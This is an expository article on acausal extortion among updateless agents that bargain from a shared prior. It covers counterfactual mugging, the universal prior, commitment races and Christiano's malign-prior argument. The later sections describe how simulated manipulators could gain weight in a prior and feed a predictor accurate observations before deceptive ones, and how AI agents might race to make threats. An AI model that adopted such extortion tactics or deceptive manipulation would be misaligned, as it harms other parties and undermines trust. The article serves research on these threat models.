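# Acausal extortion through the prior that updateless agents use to bargain

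## What updateless agents, universal priors and acausal threats are

Acausal extortion through a shared prior is a problem in decision theory and bargaining theory. It concerns updateless agents, which choose a policy (a rule for what to do in every situation they might meet) that does well on average over all the worlds they thought possible at the start. Some of those worlds may have inhabitants who can work out an agent's policy and arrange to make things worse if it doesn't suit them. The agent has a reason to give in if it still counts such a world after learning that it doesn't live there. If two such agents bargain and judge their agreement by a broad prior that both accept, the inhabitants of worlds in that prior might influence the agreement too. The question is whether such extortion could work and, if so, what an agent could do about it.

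Most of the relevant literature consists of posts and comment threads on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. It starts with two posts, Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) and Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The *Timeline of decision theory*, an online chronology, dates the first to 19 March and the second to 13 August. Dai's theory only later got the name "updateless decision theory".

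### Choosing a policy before looking

Decision theory in its usual form gives an agent a prior (probabilities for the ways the world might be), a utility for each outcome, and the instruction to maximise expected utility. When the agent observes something, it revises the probabilities and picks the act that does best by the revised figures. Call such an agent updateful. On seeing an observation *o*, it chooses the act *a* that maximises

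Σ P(w | o) × U(w, a), summed over all worlds w.

An updateless agent never makes that revision. It chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ P(w) × U(w, π), summed over all worlds w,

where P(w) is the prior probability of world w and U(w, π) is the utility of how w turns out if the agent follows π. It then does whatever π prescribes for the situation it finds itself in. Its observations still matter, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, but they never remove a world from the sum.

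This usually makes no difference. Suppose an act performed on seeing *o* has effects only in worlds where the agent sees *o*. The sum then splits into one part per observation, and the part for *o* is Σ P(w) × U(w, a) over the worlds in which *o* occurs. The updateful agent maximises the same quantity divided by P(o), the total probability of those worlds, and dividing by a constant doesn't change how the acts rank. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, a program states the probability that the next ball is red, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the colour that comes up. Its best policy is to say 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Updating would produce the same figures, but the program only looks for the outputs that score best over all the orders in which the balls might come out.

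Dai models the agent as a program and a possible world as another program that calls the agent's program at some point in its run, so the agent's output determines how every such world continues. A component that Dai calls a "mathematical intuition" and leaves unspecified supplies the probabilities of these consequences. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, formalized the idea and distinguished two versions. In the original version, the agent receives an input and looks for the best output for that input alone. In the version Dai proposed in February 2010, the agent looks for the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs, then gives the output that the mapping assigns to its input. The formula above expresses this second version.

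The repair matters when an agent has to coordinate its actions across different situations. Suppose two copies of a program are in rooms marked 1 and 2, and they get $10 only if they press different buttons. A copy that considers only its own button can't choose, because the right choice depends on what the other copy presses. A program that compares all four policies for which button to press in each room finds two that earn the money (left in room 1 and right in room 2, or the reverse). Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way and press different buttons.

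### Counterfactual mugging

The two formulas give different answers when someone in one world acts on a prediction of what the agent would do in another. In Nesov's example, a predictor called Omega, whose honesty and accuracy are beyond doubt, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks for $100. On heads, it pays $10,000, but only if it predicts that the person would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega explains this and reports that the coin landed tails, so paying now would bring no benefit. Nesov stipulates that the deal happens only once and asks readers to suppose that the coin is deterministic, so that they can't justify paying by appealing to a large share of quantum branches where it landed heads.

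Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays. An updateful agent has learned that the coin landed tails, gives heads a probability of zero, and sees only the loss of $100. This holds for both of the main academic theories, causal decision theory (which ranks acts by what they bring about) and evidential decision theory (which ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be). As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the forum's reference entry, points out, agents of either kind refuse Omega when it asks, though they would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had put the deal to them beforehand.

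Nesov's readers disagreed about whether paying is sensible. One objected that the coin has already landed, the game won't be repeated, and handing over $100 cannot raise anyone's chance of getting $10,000. Defenders answered that a person who wants to be the sort who pays when asked has to pay when asked. Both sides can agree on every figure in the example and still disagree about whether to judge an act by what the agent now knows or by the policy it belongs to.

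Omega does not have to be infallible. Dai models the mugging as a short program and leaves the agent to estimate the predictor's accuracy. If Omega predicts an agent correctly with probability q, then paying raises the expected reward on heads by (2q − 1) × $10,000. With Nesov's stakes, paying is the better policy when q exceeds 0.505. The larger the reward is relative to the payment, the closer this threshold gets to 0.5.

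The prior matters a good deal more. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who *would have refused* Omega. Let the agent expect No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. Paying Omega is now worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. (Another commenter got 9/29, or 0.31, having entered the payment as $1,000.)

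Some in the thread wanted to dismiss No-mega because, once Omega has appeared, the chance of No-mega is practically zero. One reply noted that an updateless agent cannot do this, since it is supposed to follow the policy that was best before it met anybody. Another suggestion was that every No-mega has an equally probable opposite, who rewards those who pay, so the two cancel. They do cancel if their prior weights are equal, which depends on where the weights come from.

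### The universal prior

Someone who wants to rule out as little as possible in advance needs a prior over a very large class of hypotheses. The usual candidate is the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Start with a reference machine, a general-purpose computer that can run any program. Treat each hypothesis as a program that prints a sequence of observations, and write the programs in bits so that no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. A program n bits long then has weight 2^(−n), and the probability of seeing a sequence x is

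P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The weight of a program is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. On a toy machine with only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111, the weights would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis 10 bits shorter than another gets 2^10 = 1,024 times as much weight. The prior is a precise form of the old preference for simple explanations. Nobody can compute it exactly, because that would require knowing whether each program will ever print anything more. Its advocates treat it as an ideal to approximate.

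A program's weight in the universal prior depends only on its length, not on how long it runs or how large a world it computes. A few lines of code may describe simple laws of physics that, run for long enough, produce living things. The argument that the universal prior contains manipulators starts from this possibility. A manipulator is an inhabitant of some world in the prior who acts there to change the policy of an agent elsewhere.

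The length of a program also depends on the reference machine. Any reference machine can simulate any other if it first reads a translator, a prefix of fixed length c bits. A hypothesis that takes n bits on the second machine therefore takes at most n + c bits on the first, so moving from the second machine to the first shrinks its weight by at most a factor of 2^c. This bound is the same for every hypothesis, but it can be very large, since a 100-bit translator allows a factor of about 10^30.

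This matters fairly little to an updateful agent, because hypotheses that predict wrongly drop out as observations come in, and enough evidence will swamp any fixed factor between hypotheses that make different predictions. The same is true of an updateless agent when its decision splits up by observation, as with the urn, but not in cases like the mugging. Suppose Omega's world is one program and No-mega's is another. If the two programs are equally long, p is 1/2 and the agent refuses Omega. If Omega's program is two bits shorter, it weighs four times as much, p falls to 1/5, and the agent pays. A change of machine can easily make a two-bit difference, and no later observation will correct the result.

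Researchers disagree about whether there is a right machine to choose. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, discussed this in comments on a later post by Dai, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). She expects that there is a correct family of priors, all within a constant factor of each other, but that no single member is uniquely correct. An agent with a given prior will tend to do well in worlds typical of that prior, and no prior does best in every world. Dai had already said that he would find this kind of answer unsatisfying. He has some reason to if the agent never updates, because a constant factor can then greatly affect what it does.

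### Influence without contact

In the mugging, an agent that would pay on tails is richer on heads, although no signal passes between the two outcomes. This kind of influence is acausal, meaning that it works through someone's prediction or simulation of a choice. Soares and Fallenstein discuss perhaps the simplest case in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Two identical deterministic programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal reasoner assumes that its opponent cooperates with some fixed probability p, calculates an expected payoff of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, and defects whatever p is. But identical programs must make the same choice, so the only possible results are 2 each or 1 each. A program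 that takes this into account cooperates out of self-interest.

Cooperating can be the better move even when the opponent isn't an exact copy of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein also describe an opponent who can predict the agent's move with 90% accuracy. If that opponent plays whatever move it predicts, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

The same mechanism can connect two worlds in a prior. Suppose somebody in world A works out what an agent in world B would do, and acts on the answer. The agent in B is updateless and includes A in its sum, so when it compares policies it has to consider how the person in A would respond to each. The agent's choice of policy therefore affects what happens in A, and the person's responses affect which policy is best, even though neither receives anything from the other. This requires the person to have a decent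 model of the agent, and the agent to have a decent idea of what A contains.

Even if world A does not exist and the person in it is only something the agent derives from one of its hypotheses, that is enough to change the sum. Dai's 2009 post also allows a reading in which every mathematical structure exists. The weights would then measure how much the agent cares about each world, and the formula would stay the same.

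All this assumes that an agent can work out what would happen if its program gave an output that it does not in fact give. For a deterministic program, such an output is logically impossible, and Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory formal way to reason about what would follow from it. In one method they tried, the agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst, searching for a proof that some act leads to each one, and takes the first act for which it finds such a proof.

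They show how this can go wrong with a program that always outputs Low, in a setting where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. The program provably never outputs Med, and anything follows from a provably false assumption, so there is a proof that outputting Med would yield 3. A search that tries Med before High will therefore recommend Med. This problem disappears when the search evaluates the program running it, but extortion requires reasoning about other agents' programs.

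The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a related objection to functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed and which is closely related to updateless choice. The theory requires an agent to consider what depends on its choice without being caused by it, but doesn't specify how to compute that dependence. Any argument about extortion across worlds has the same problem, because it needs statements such as "if the agent's policy were to refuse, the threatener would do this", and there is no agreed method for deriving them.

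### Threats and offers

In both a threat and an offer, one party says what it will do if the other complies and what it will do if the other refuses. With a threat, but not an offer, refusing leaves the target worse off than the baseline, which is how the target would have fared if the two had never dealt with each other. If a neighbour offers $50 to have his lawn mowed, anyone who says no is where they were before. If a man demands $50 from a shopkeeper and says he will otherwise break the shop window, a shopkeeper who refuses ends up below the baseline. Extortion is a demand backed by a threat.

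By this test, Nesov's mugging is an offer, despite its name. It becomes a threat if the predictor never gives a reward and, on heads, destroys $10,000 of the agent's property unless the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The values before the toss are as follows.

| Scheme | Agent would pay | Agent would refuse | Predictor stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of $10,000 on heads | $4,950 | $0 | $0 |
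| Loss of $10,000 on heads | −$50 | −$5,000 | $0 |

Paying beats refusing by $4,950 in both rows, so an agent that takes the predictor's scheme as given and maximises the sum will pay in both. In the second row, though, it would have done better if the predictor had never taken an interest in it. The last column distinguishes the offer from the threat, and the comparison between paying and refusing doesn't use it. That column is easy to fill in here, but telling threats from offers becomes difficult when nobody can say what the other party would have done without any dealings.

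### Where the argument comes from

The case for extortion through a shared prior has to be pieced together from mostly separate discussions of updateless choice, the universal prior and commitment races. In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing itself before it learns what the others have committed to.

Dai's 2023 post and its comments come close to connecting these ideas, since they discuss updateless agents, the choice of prior and bargaining with simulators. Dai lists the problems that updateless decision theory has opened up, including commitment races, and writes that he is no longer sure the theory is even on the right track. Kosoy, who also discusses priors, suspects that one type of agent in her own theory would always come to believe that it lives in a simulation, and would end up trading with whoever runs it. Neither of them argues there that the inhabitants of a prior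 could extort concessions from two agents who use it to bargain, though other work may well do so.

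## Why agents with different beliefs might bargain from an early shared prior

Two agents might bargain from an old prior because bargaining from their current beliefs is unsafe. An agent that learns about its opponent and adjusts gives the opponent something to exploit. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the first driver's listed first.

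| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. The other driver's best option is then to swerve and get −1 rather than −10, so the first to throw out the wheel wins. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

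Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) that many agents face this kind of pressure. He means agents that choose acts entirely by their expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless its reputation matters enough. Among these agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

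Here, committing "first" means committing before learning of the other agents' commitments, regardless of clock time. Each agent learns about the others in some order as it thinks. If, before committing, an agent works out by thought alone that its opponent will never swerve, it has already moved second, even if the two never meet.

The agents would all do better if they thought for longer before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest, so they commit while they still know too little. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

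Both rules are reasonable ways to define a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point (what each party expects to get if bargaining fails). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose two parties who care only about money divide $10, the second can't take more than $5, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first $6.67 and the second $3.33. If each insists on the rule that favours it, their demands add up to $11.67, and each thinks the other is bullying it.

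One commenter on the post objected that a commitment is useless unless the opponent sees it, so a driver can defeat the trick by wearing a blindfold. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is much like committing to act on one's prior beliefs and hoping that the other side adjusts. An agent that declines to simulate its opponent is in the same position, since the opponent can still simulate it.

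### Why the race rewards an early prior

Suppose a driver believes with probability p that the opponent will notice a commitment and swerve, and with probability 1 − p that the opponent has already thrown the wheel away. Committing has an expected value of p − 10(1 − p). If two drivers who wait both end up swerving, waiting has an expected value of −(1 − p), so committing is better when p exceeds 0.9. A driver who starts at 0.95 expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from waiting, so by its own beliefs it should fix its policy before learning more. If both drivers start at 0.95, they will both commit for this reason and crash.

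Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and concludes that agents have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible. Abram Demski, who has worked on formal versions of updateless choice, points out that this works well against updateful opponents. They have to respond to whatever policy the updateless agent has fixed, so the updateless agent can bully them or refuse to be bullied. Two updateless agents have no such advantage over each other. Each wants to settle its policy before looking at the other, but also wants to know how the other will react to that policy. Demski describes the result as a race to make the least informed decision.

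The race also affects which prior an agent would like to have used. As Kokotajlo notes, an updateless agent still gives in to demands that its starting beliefs treat as already made. If it becomes updateless only after learning that an opponent has committed, it is too late to deter that opponent. It would have done better to judge its policy using only what it knew before learning of the commitment. The same reasoning applies to anything it knew then, so the pressure is always towards a prior based on less knowledge.

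Updateless theorists disagree about how far back to go. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, which draws on a week of asking many of them, gives the strongest view as "as early as possible", including commitments from before the agent existed. A commenter on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* goes further, describing an agent that has just woken up, has seen nothing of the world, and has its own utility function in a sealed envelope. Before opening the envelope, the agent could commit to cooperating with every other agent in the same position. This would probably raise total utility, and so each agent's expected utility. But to make this commitment, the agent needs some idea of who else might be in that position and what their envelopes might contain. It therefore needs a prior over agents and worlds, and the others need a similar one.

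### Doubts about a solution

Yudkowsky thinks that only agents who respond foolishly to a committed opponent get into these races, and that a sensible agent would turn down unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable. Dai replied that he was less sure a good solution exists, even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others seemed stuck at roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, and Dai could not see how to turn that into a decision theory, even an informal one. He found it plausible that the "solution" is just everyone trying to win the race as cleverly as they can, or some messy mix of racing and trading. Yudkowsky granted that there is a structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution would need.

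In the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Kosoy gives a reason to expect no perfect answer. An agent with any sane decision theory swerves when it plays Chicken against a rock that always goes straight. If an agent with an ideal theory plays against a copy of itself, the outcome has to be symmetric, such as a coin toss over who swerves. The rock does better against this agent than the copy does, so no theory can be the best one to have against every opponent.

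Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updatelessness, argued in 2024 that the difficulty is a trade-off between learning and what he calls strategicness. An agent can respond better if its later acts depend on what it learns. In Chicken, for example, it can wait to see what its opponent does and go straight only if the opponent doesn't. But an opponent who knows this will go straight and win. Thinking about an opponent's incentives can put the agent at the same disadvantage as watching the opponent, because its conclusions may change what it does.

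The agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on all the facts, the opponent can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent is again updateless about them. According to Soto, no rule that holds regardless of an agent's beliefs can determine which facts it should respond to. The agent has to judge this by its prior, before it has the facts. Updateless agents with different priors may therefore settle on policies that clash, and they won't revise those policies when they discover the clash.

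Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness has never meant refusing to learn or fearing information. In his view, learning is just reacting to news as one's past self would have wanted, so an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant unless a perverse opponent would punish it for knowing something, even though doing so harms the opponent. Soto agreed and said his talk of frightened agents had been something of a caricature. He meant that an agent chooses whether to let an act depend on a piece of information, and it can choose not to even when it knows the information.

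That answer seems right but incomplete. Yudkowsky's point shows that an updateless agent does as well as it can by its own prior, but not that two such agents will do well together, which would require their priors to recommend compatible policies. Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would solve this problem. As a Go player improves, beating a human gets easier but beating a copy of oneself does not, and he thinks reaching efficient agreements is more like the second task.

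### The case for a shared prior

If the trouble comes from having different priors, the parties might agree to use the same one. Suppose parties 1 and 2 are choosing a joint policy π, which says what each of them does in every situation. With separate priors, party i values it at

Σ P_i(w) × U_i(w, π), summed over all worlds w.

With a shared prior, a single P replaces P_1 and P_2. The parties still want different things and must bargain, for example by the Nash solution, but they no longer disagree about probabilities.

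An example with two farmers shows what agents could gain by bargaining from a shared prior. A storm will ruin one of their farms. The farmer who is spared could send the other grain that costs $100 to give up and is worth $300 to someone with a ruined farm. If the odds are even, each expects to gain 0.5 × $300 − 0.5 × $100 = $100 if both promise to do this. Before they sign, each studies the clouds and becomes 90% sure that the storm will hit the other's farm. Each now expects 0.1 × $300 − 0.9 × $100 = −$60 from the deal, so both refuse. If they agree to evaluate the deal using the even odds they started from, both will accept it.

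The general argument has three premises: differing priors cause conflict, a prior from before the parties' beliefs diverged is neutral between them, and the universal prior is a natural candidate because it assumes so little. Soto's work supports something like the first premise. None of Soto, Kokotajlo or Dai recommends the universal prior as a basis for bargaining, so anyone making the argument has to add the second and third premises.

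In the nearest proposal, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested committing in advance to agree with any future bargaining partner on a model of the world, and then to apply a solution such as Nash's. The parties would share probabilities, but they would base them on what they knew when they met, not on an early prior. Kokotajlo thought this might be a reasonable commitment, but he worried about otherwise cooperative agents who refuse to agree on a model, and he had seen other promising commitments turn out to be dangerous.

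### Whether differing priors cause conflict

Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, point out that a theory that allows people different priors and assumes nothing else puts almost no limit on how their beliefs relate to each other. Two updateless agents could therefore disagree about practically anything that matters to a deal, including what would happen if they made no deal.

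In the discussion under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Kosoy describes a more specific model in which each agent starts by demanding its best possible payoff and gradually lowers its demands until some group of agents can guarantee what its members demand. How fast an agent lowers its demands depends partly on its prior. Three identical agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma all cooperate, but if the three agents lower their demands at different speeds, one may defect while the other two cooperate, or all three may defect. This is only suggestive, because Kosoy was describing unpublished work and called some of the claims half-baked.

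But disagreement doesn't always prevent a deal. If each farmer had become 90% sure that the storm would hit *his own* farm, each would have valued the promise at 0.9 × $300 − 0.1 × $100 = $260, and both would have been more eager to sign than at even odds. People make bets for the same reason. A bargaining rule doesn't need a single prior either. The Nash solution only needs to know how much each side values a policy, which each side can calculate from its own beliefs.

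Economists have studied a case where disagreement looks especially harmful because both sides expect to have more bargaining power later. Suppose two parties can divide $100 today or $90 tomorrow, and tomorrow one of them will make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, which lets that party keep everything. If each is certain that it will make the offer, each refuses anything below $90 today. Together they want $180, so they fail to agree today. With a shared prior, their expected shares of tomorrow's $90 add up to $90, so $100 today is enough to satisfy both.

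Yildiz shows in *Bargaining without a Common Prior* that such optimism can delay agreement, but that the parties agree at once if they will stay optimistic enough for long enough. Suppose the $100 shrinks by 10% a day with no final day, and each party is certain it will make every future offer. Tomorrow's proposer can't take everything, because the other party could also wait. If each party expects a share v of what is left tomorrow, the proposer must offer 0.9v and keeps 1 − 0.9v. Each expects to be the proposer, so v = 1 − 0.9v, which makes v about 0.53. Each would then accept about $47 today. Together that is about $95, less than the $100 available, so they can agree even though their beliefs can't both be true. However, Yildiz's parties haven't locked in their demands, as they would have in a commitment race.

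Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo come closer to supporting an early agreement. They study experts with different beliefs who have to make a decision together. Experts who bargain after seeing the data can end up worse off in every state of the world than if they had bargained beforehand over a procedure for using it. This favours agreeing on a policy before the evidence comes in, but the benefit seems to come from the timing, and the experts can get it without adopting a shared prior.

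Agents can also limit the damage without agreeing on probabilities. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off than they would have been under the old method. It cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues, which gives conditions under which each agent prefers to adopt the same change and none does worse than by conceding fully to the others' demands. The agenda treats those conditions as assumptions to relax or understand better, and it acknowledges that agents who commit too late may lose the opportunity.

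A shared prior isn't sufficient either, because going back to it solves the problem only for parties who have somehow agreed to act jointly. The two drivers who crashed both believed that an opponent would swerve with probability 0.95. They crashed because each chose only its own policy. To avoid this, they would have had to use the prior to evaluate a *joint* policy, such as both swerving.

### Whether an earlier prior is neutral

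John Harsanyi gave the standard reason for expecting people with different beliefs to share a prior. In papers published in 1967 and 1968, he analysed games whose players don't know each other's preferences or information. Each player then needs beliefs about the others' beliefs, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. Harsanyi avoided this endless sequence by supposing that chance first draws a type for each player, which includes everything private to that player, from a distribution P that all the players know. Each player learns its own type t and then believes P(w | t), so all disagreement comes from differences in information. Economists call this the common prior assumption. Robert Aumann and others defended it by arguing that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs.

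If the assumption holds, the parties can set aside what each has privately learned and arrive at the same P, as the farmers did when they went back to even odds. Harsanyi's players update on their types and act on the results, but updateless bargainers keep judging their joint policy by P. The bargainers could also adopt a prior that neither of them ever held, whereas Harsanyi's P is meant to explain the players' actual beliefs.

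Robin Hanson argues in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that people's beliefs about the origins of their priors should constrain which priors they can rationally hold. Someone who learned that a probe had randomly altered his prior a few minutes ago would probably want to undo the change. By the same reasoning, two parties who trace their disagreement to an accident have some reason to set it aside. Hanson notes that standard Bayesian models treat everyone's prior as common knowledge, which leaves no room for uncertainty about where it came from. His argument also helps only if the parties agree well enough about the origins of their priors.

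Even a prior that both parties once held may favour one of them. Suppose the farmers had originally given an 80% chance that the storm would hit the northern farm. The promise would then be worth $220 to the northern farmer and −$20 to the southern farmer, who would want different terms. The 80% is impartial in that neither farmer's later evidence affected it, but it still gives one of them a better bargaining position, and the other might reasonably ask why it should be binding.

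Demski raises a deeper objection to moral theories that ask people to reason from behind a veil of ignorance, as if they didn't know their own place in the world. In practice, he argues, people's beliefs are similar because they have spent a long time learning about the same reality. If they set aside what they have learned, they lose the reason to expect agreement, and they can no longer tell whether others have stepped behind the same veil. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* similarly argues that reasonable priors should eventually reach agreement, but that an updateless agent can't rely on this. Soto thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences could get behind even approximately the same veil.

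This is a serious problem for the second premise, because going further back removes the information that had brought the parties' beliefs closer together as well as the information that made them differ.

### Whether the universal prior is common ground

If every agent that forgot enough ended up with the universal prior, that would answer Demski. The universal prior has some appeal as a shared prior because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, so no party whose world is computable can complain that the prior excludes it. Strangers who can't communicate also need a prior that each can expect the other to think of, and one that presupposes little might be easier to guess than one built on local facts. But this argument from salience gives neither party a reason to think that the prior is correct.

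A commenter in *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* thinks that there is no objective prior over all mathematically possible worlds, and isn't convinced that anyone should care about the other worlds. If a prior's weights partly express how much an agent cares about each world, an agent that adopts another's prior is changing its own priorities. It might do so in exchange for a good enough deal, but this would be a concession, and the agent would want to bargain over it like any other.

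Even if the farmers agree to use "the universal prior", they still have to choose a reference machine, and a two-bit difference can matter as much here as it did with Omega and No-mega. Suppose one machine makes the program for a storm in the north two bits shorter than the program for a storm in the south, and no other program bears on the matter. The northern storm then has a probability of 80%, and the original promise is a losing deal for the southern farmer. If a different machine reverses the two lengths, the promise is a losing deal for the northern farmer instead.

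Even after agents choose a prior, they can only approximate it, and two approximations that stop at different points may weigh the same worlds differently. More computation might bring the approximations closer together, but Demski points out that thinking longer is a kind of updating. An agent that stops early relies on poor estimates, and the best available theory of uncertainty about mathematics guarantees almost nothing about estimates at that stage. An agent that continues may discover what its opponent's program does and lose the advantage of not knowing. Two agents could avoid much of this by using the same machine, approximation method and stopping point. Agents with a common designer might manage that, but strangers in different worlds would have to guess all three.

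## How manipulators could gain weight in the universal prior

Two bargainers' universal prior will include worlds with intelligent inhabitants, whatever reference machine they choose. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, argued in a 2016 blog post that some of those inhabitants could control a large part of what the prior predicts whenever somebody uses it for an important decision. People who accept this call the universal prior "malign". *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on LessWrong, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025 that explain, modify or dispute the argument.

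In Christiano's example, someone records a camera's output as a string of bits, uses the universal prior to predict the next bits, and bases economic decisions on the forecast. Updateless bargainers use the prior to compare policies instead, but they give each program the same initial weight as the predictor does, so they also need to know how much of the prior manipulators could control.

### Christiano's argument

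The argument starts from worlds with short programs, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. Its simple rules can produce very complicated patterns. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, estimates that a program needs about 4 bytes for these rules on a favourable machine, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 to say which cell to read. He allows about 16 bytes in all and gives 10 to 1,000 as a reasonable range. The figure for the starting pattern is a guess. Xu's evidence is that patterns of 10 to 12 cells can grow forever or, under slightly different rules, copy themselves, but both behaviours are far simpler than thinking.

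Some inhabitants of such a world may want to influence other worlds, perhaps to gain resources there. If they discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that their world has a noticeable weight in the universal prior. Anyone elsewhere who uses the prior therefore relies partly on what happens in their world. Few civilisations need to care about this. If only one in a thousand would try to exploit it, the weight of the successful attempts falls by a factor of about 2^10, or 10 bits.

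The manipulators next have to find out who uses the prior and what those users observe, which they might do by simulating other worlds. They also need a channel, a part of their own world that a program might read and print. Xu imagines a program that runs our universe and, starting in 2100, prints 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. Anyone who could move the iron could choose what the program prints. That program has very little weight because it is long, so manipulators would look for channels with shorter descriptions.

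The manipulators send exactly what the target observes through such a channel. Their program then predicts as well as the true description of the target's world, so the evidence favors neither. When it suits them, they send something else. If their program outweighs the true description, the target will expect what they sent.

Xu argues that a program that gives correct predictions for years and then deceptive ones need not be longer than one that is always right, because nobody has to write the deception into it. The program contains only laws, starting conditions and a way of reading the output, and the inhabitants it gives rise to decide for themselves when to deceive.

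To show how a roundabout program can be the shortest, he imagines a programming language in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The language has a command that runs quoted text as ordinary Python. The shortest way to write almost anything is therefore to quote a Python program and run it, which bypasses any safety features that Python lacks. Similarly, the shortest description of what someone observes might first describe another world, whose inhabitants could interfere with the description.

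Manipulators can also choose their targets, and would ignore users whose reference machine gives the manipulators' world a long description. Xu guesses that between one world in a million and one in a billion uses a machine that suits a given group of manipulators, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to interest them. On these guesses, manipulators who concentrate on those cases gain 20 to 30 bits for the machine and another 10 for importance over a program that spreads its predictions evenly. The first gain is called the anthropic update in discussions of the argument.

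### Comparing the two descriptions

Whether the manipulators' version outweighs the real one depends on how long each description is. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes an accounting by Dai, who assumes for simplicity that the two worlds are deterministic and have the same laws but different starting conditions. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x, and K(x | y) for the extra length needed once y is available. The description of the target's observations in the real world has length

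K(laws) + K(target's starting conditions | laws) + K(pointer to the target | both).

The description of the same observations in a simulation has length

K(laws) + K(manipulators' starting conditions | laws) + K(pointer to the simulation | both).

A pointer specifies where in the world to find the observations. The simulating civilisation and its technology don't lengthen the description, because they develop from the starting conditions. Dai imagines that the manipulators have colonised their universe and run a trillion simulations at once, each a physical reconstruction of the target's world with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. If each simulation has about as short a description as the real world, the simulations together far outweigh the real world.

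The bit counts below are invented to show how the comparison works. A trillion is about 2^40.

| | Real world | Simulations, simple starting conditions | Simulations, less simple starting conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Starting conditions | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Pointer | 150 | 170 | 170 |
| Length of each description | 450 | 480 | 500 |
| Number of descriptions | 1 | 2^40 | 2^40 |
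| Total weight relative to the real world | 1 | 2^10 | 2^(−10) |

With the simpler starting conditions, each simulation has only a billionth of the weight of the real world, but together they have about a thousand times its weight. If the manipulators' starting conditions take another 20 bits to specify, the real world outweighs all the simulations combined by a factor of about a thousand.

A civilisation that runs a trillion simulations doesn't gain a trillion times the weight of one that runs a single simulation, as a reply in the discussion of Wyeth's post points out. Picking out one simulation among 2^40 takes about 40 of the pointer's 170 bits. If the manipulators ran only one simulation, its pointer could be 130 bits long, and the total weight would be the same. More copies help the manipulators only if they make it easier for a short pointer to land on one of them.

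Dai adds the condition that civilisations running such simulations must have a combined weight not much lower than that of civilisations like the target's, so civilisations at the target's stage must go on to simulate others fairly often. He thinks the number of simulations would more than compensate for the civilisations that never run any, but this also depends on how many bits the pointers take to specify.

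If the accounting is right, the target should constantly expect departures from its normal physics. Dai argues that even many uneventful years would not change this, because there are always simulations that match everything the target has seen so far. Manipulators can end a simulation soon after they intervene and use the computer to start another from a later, untouched point.

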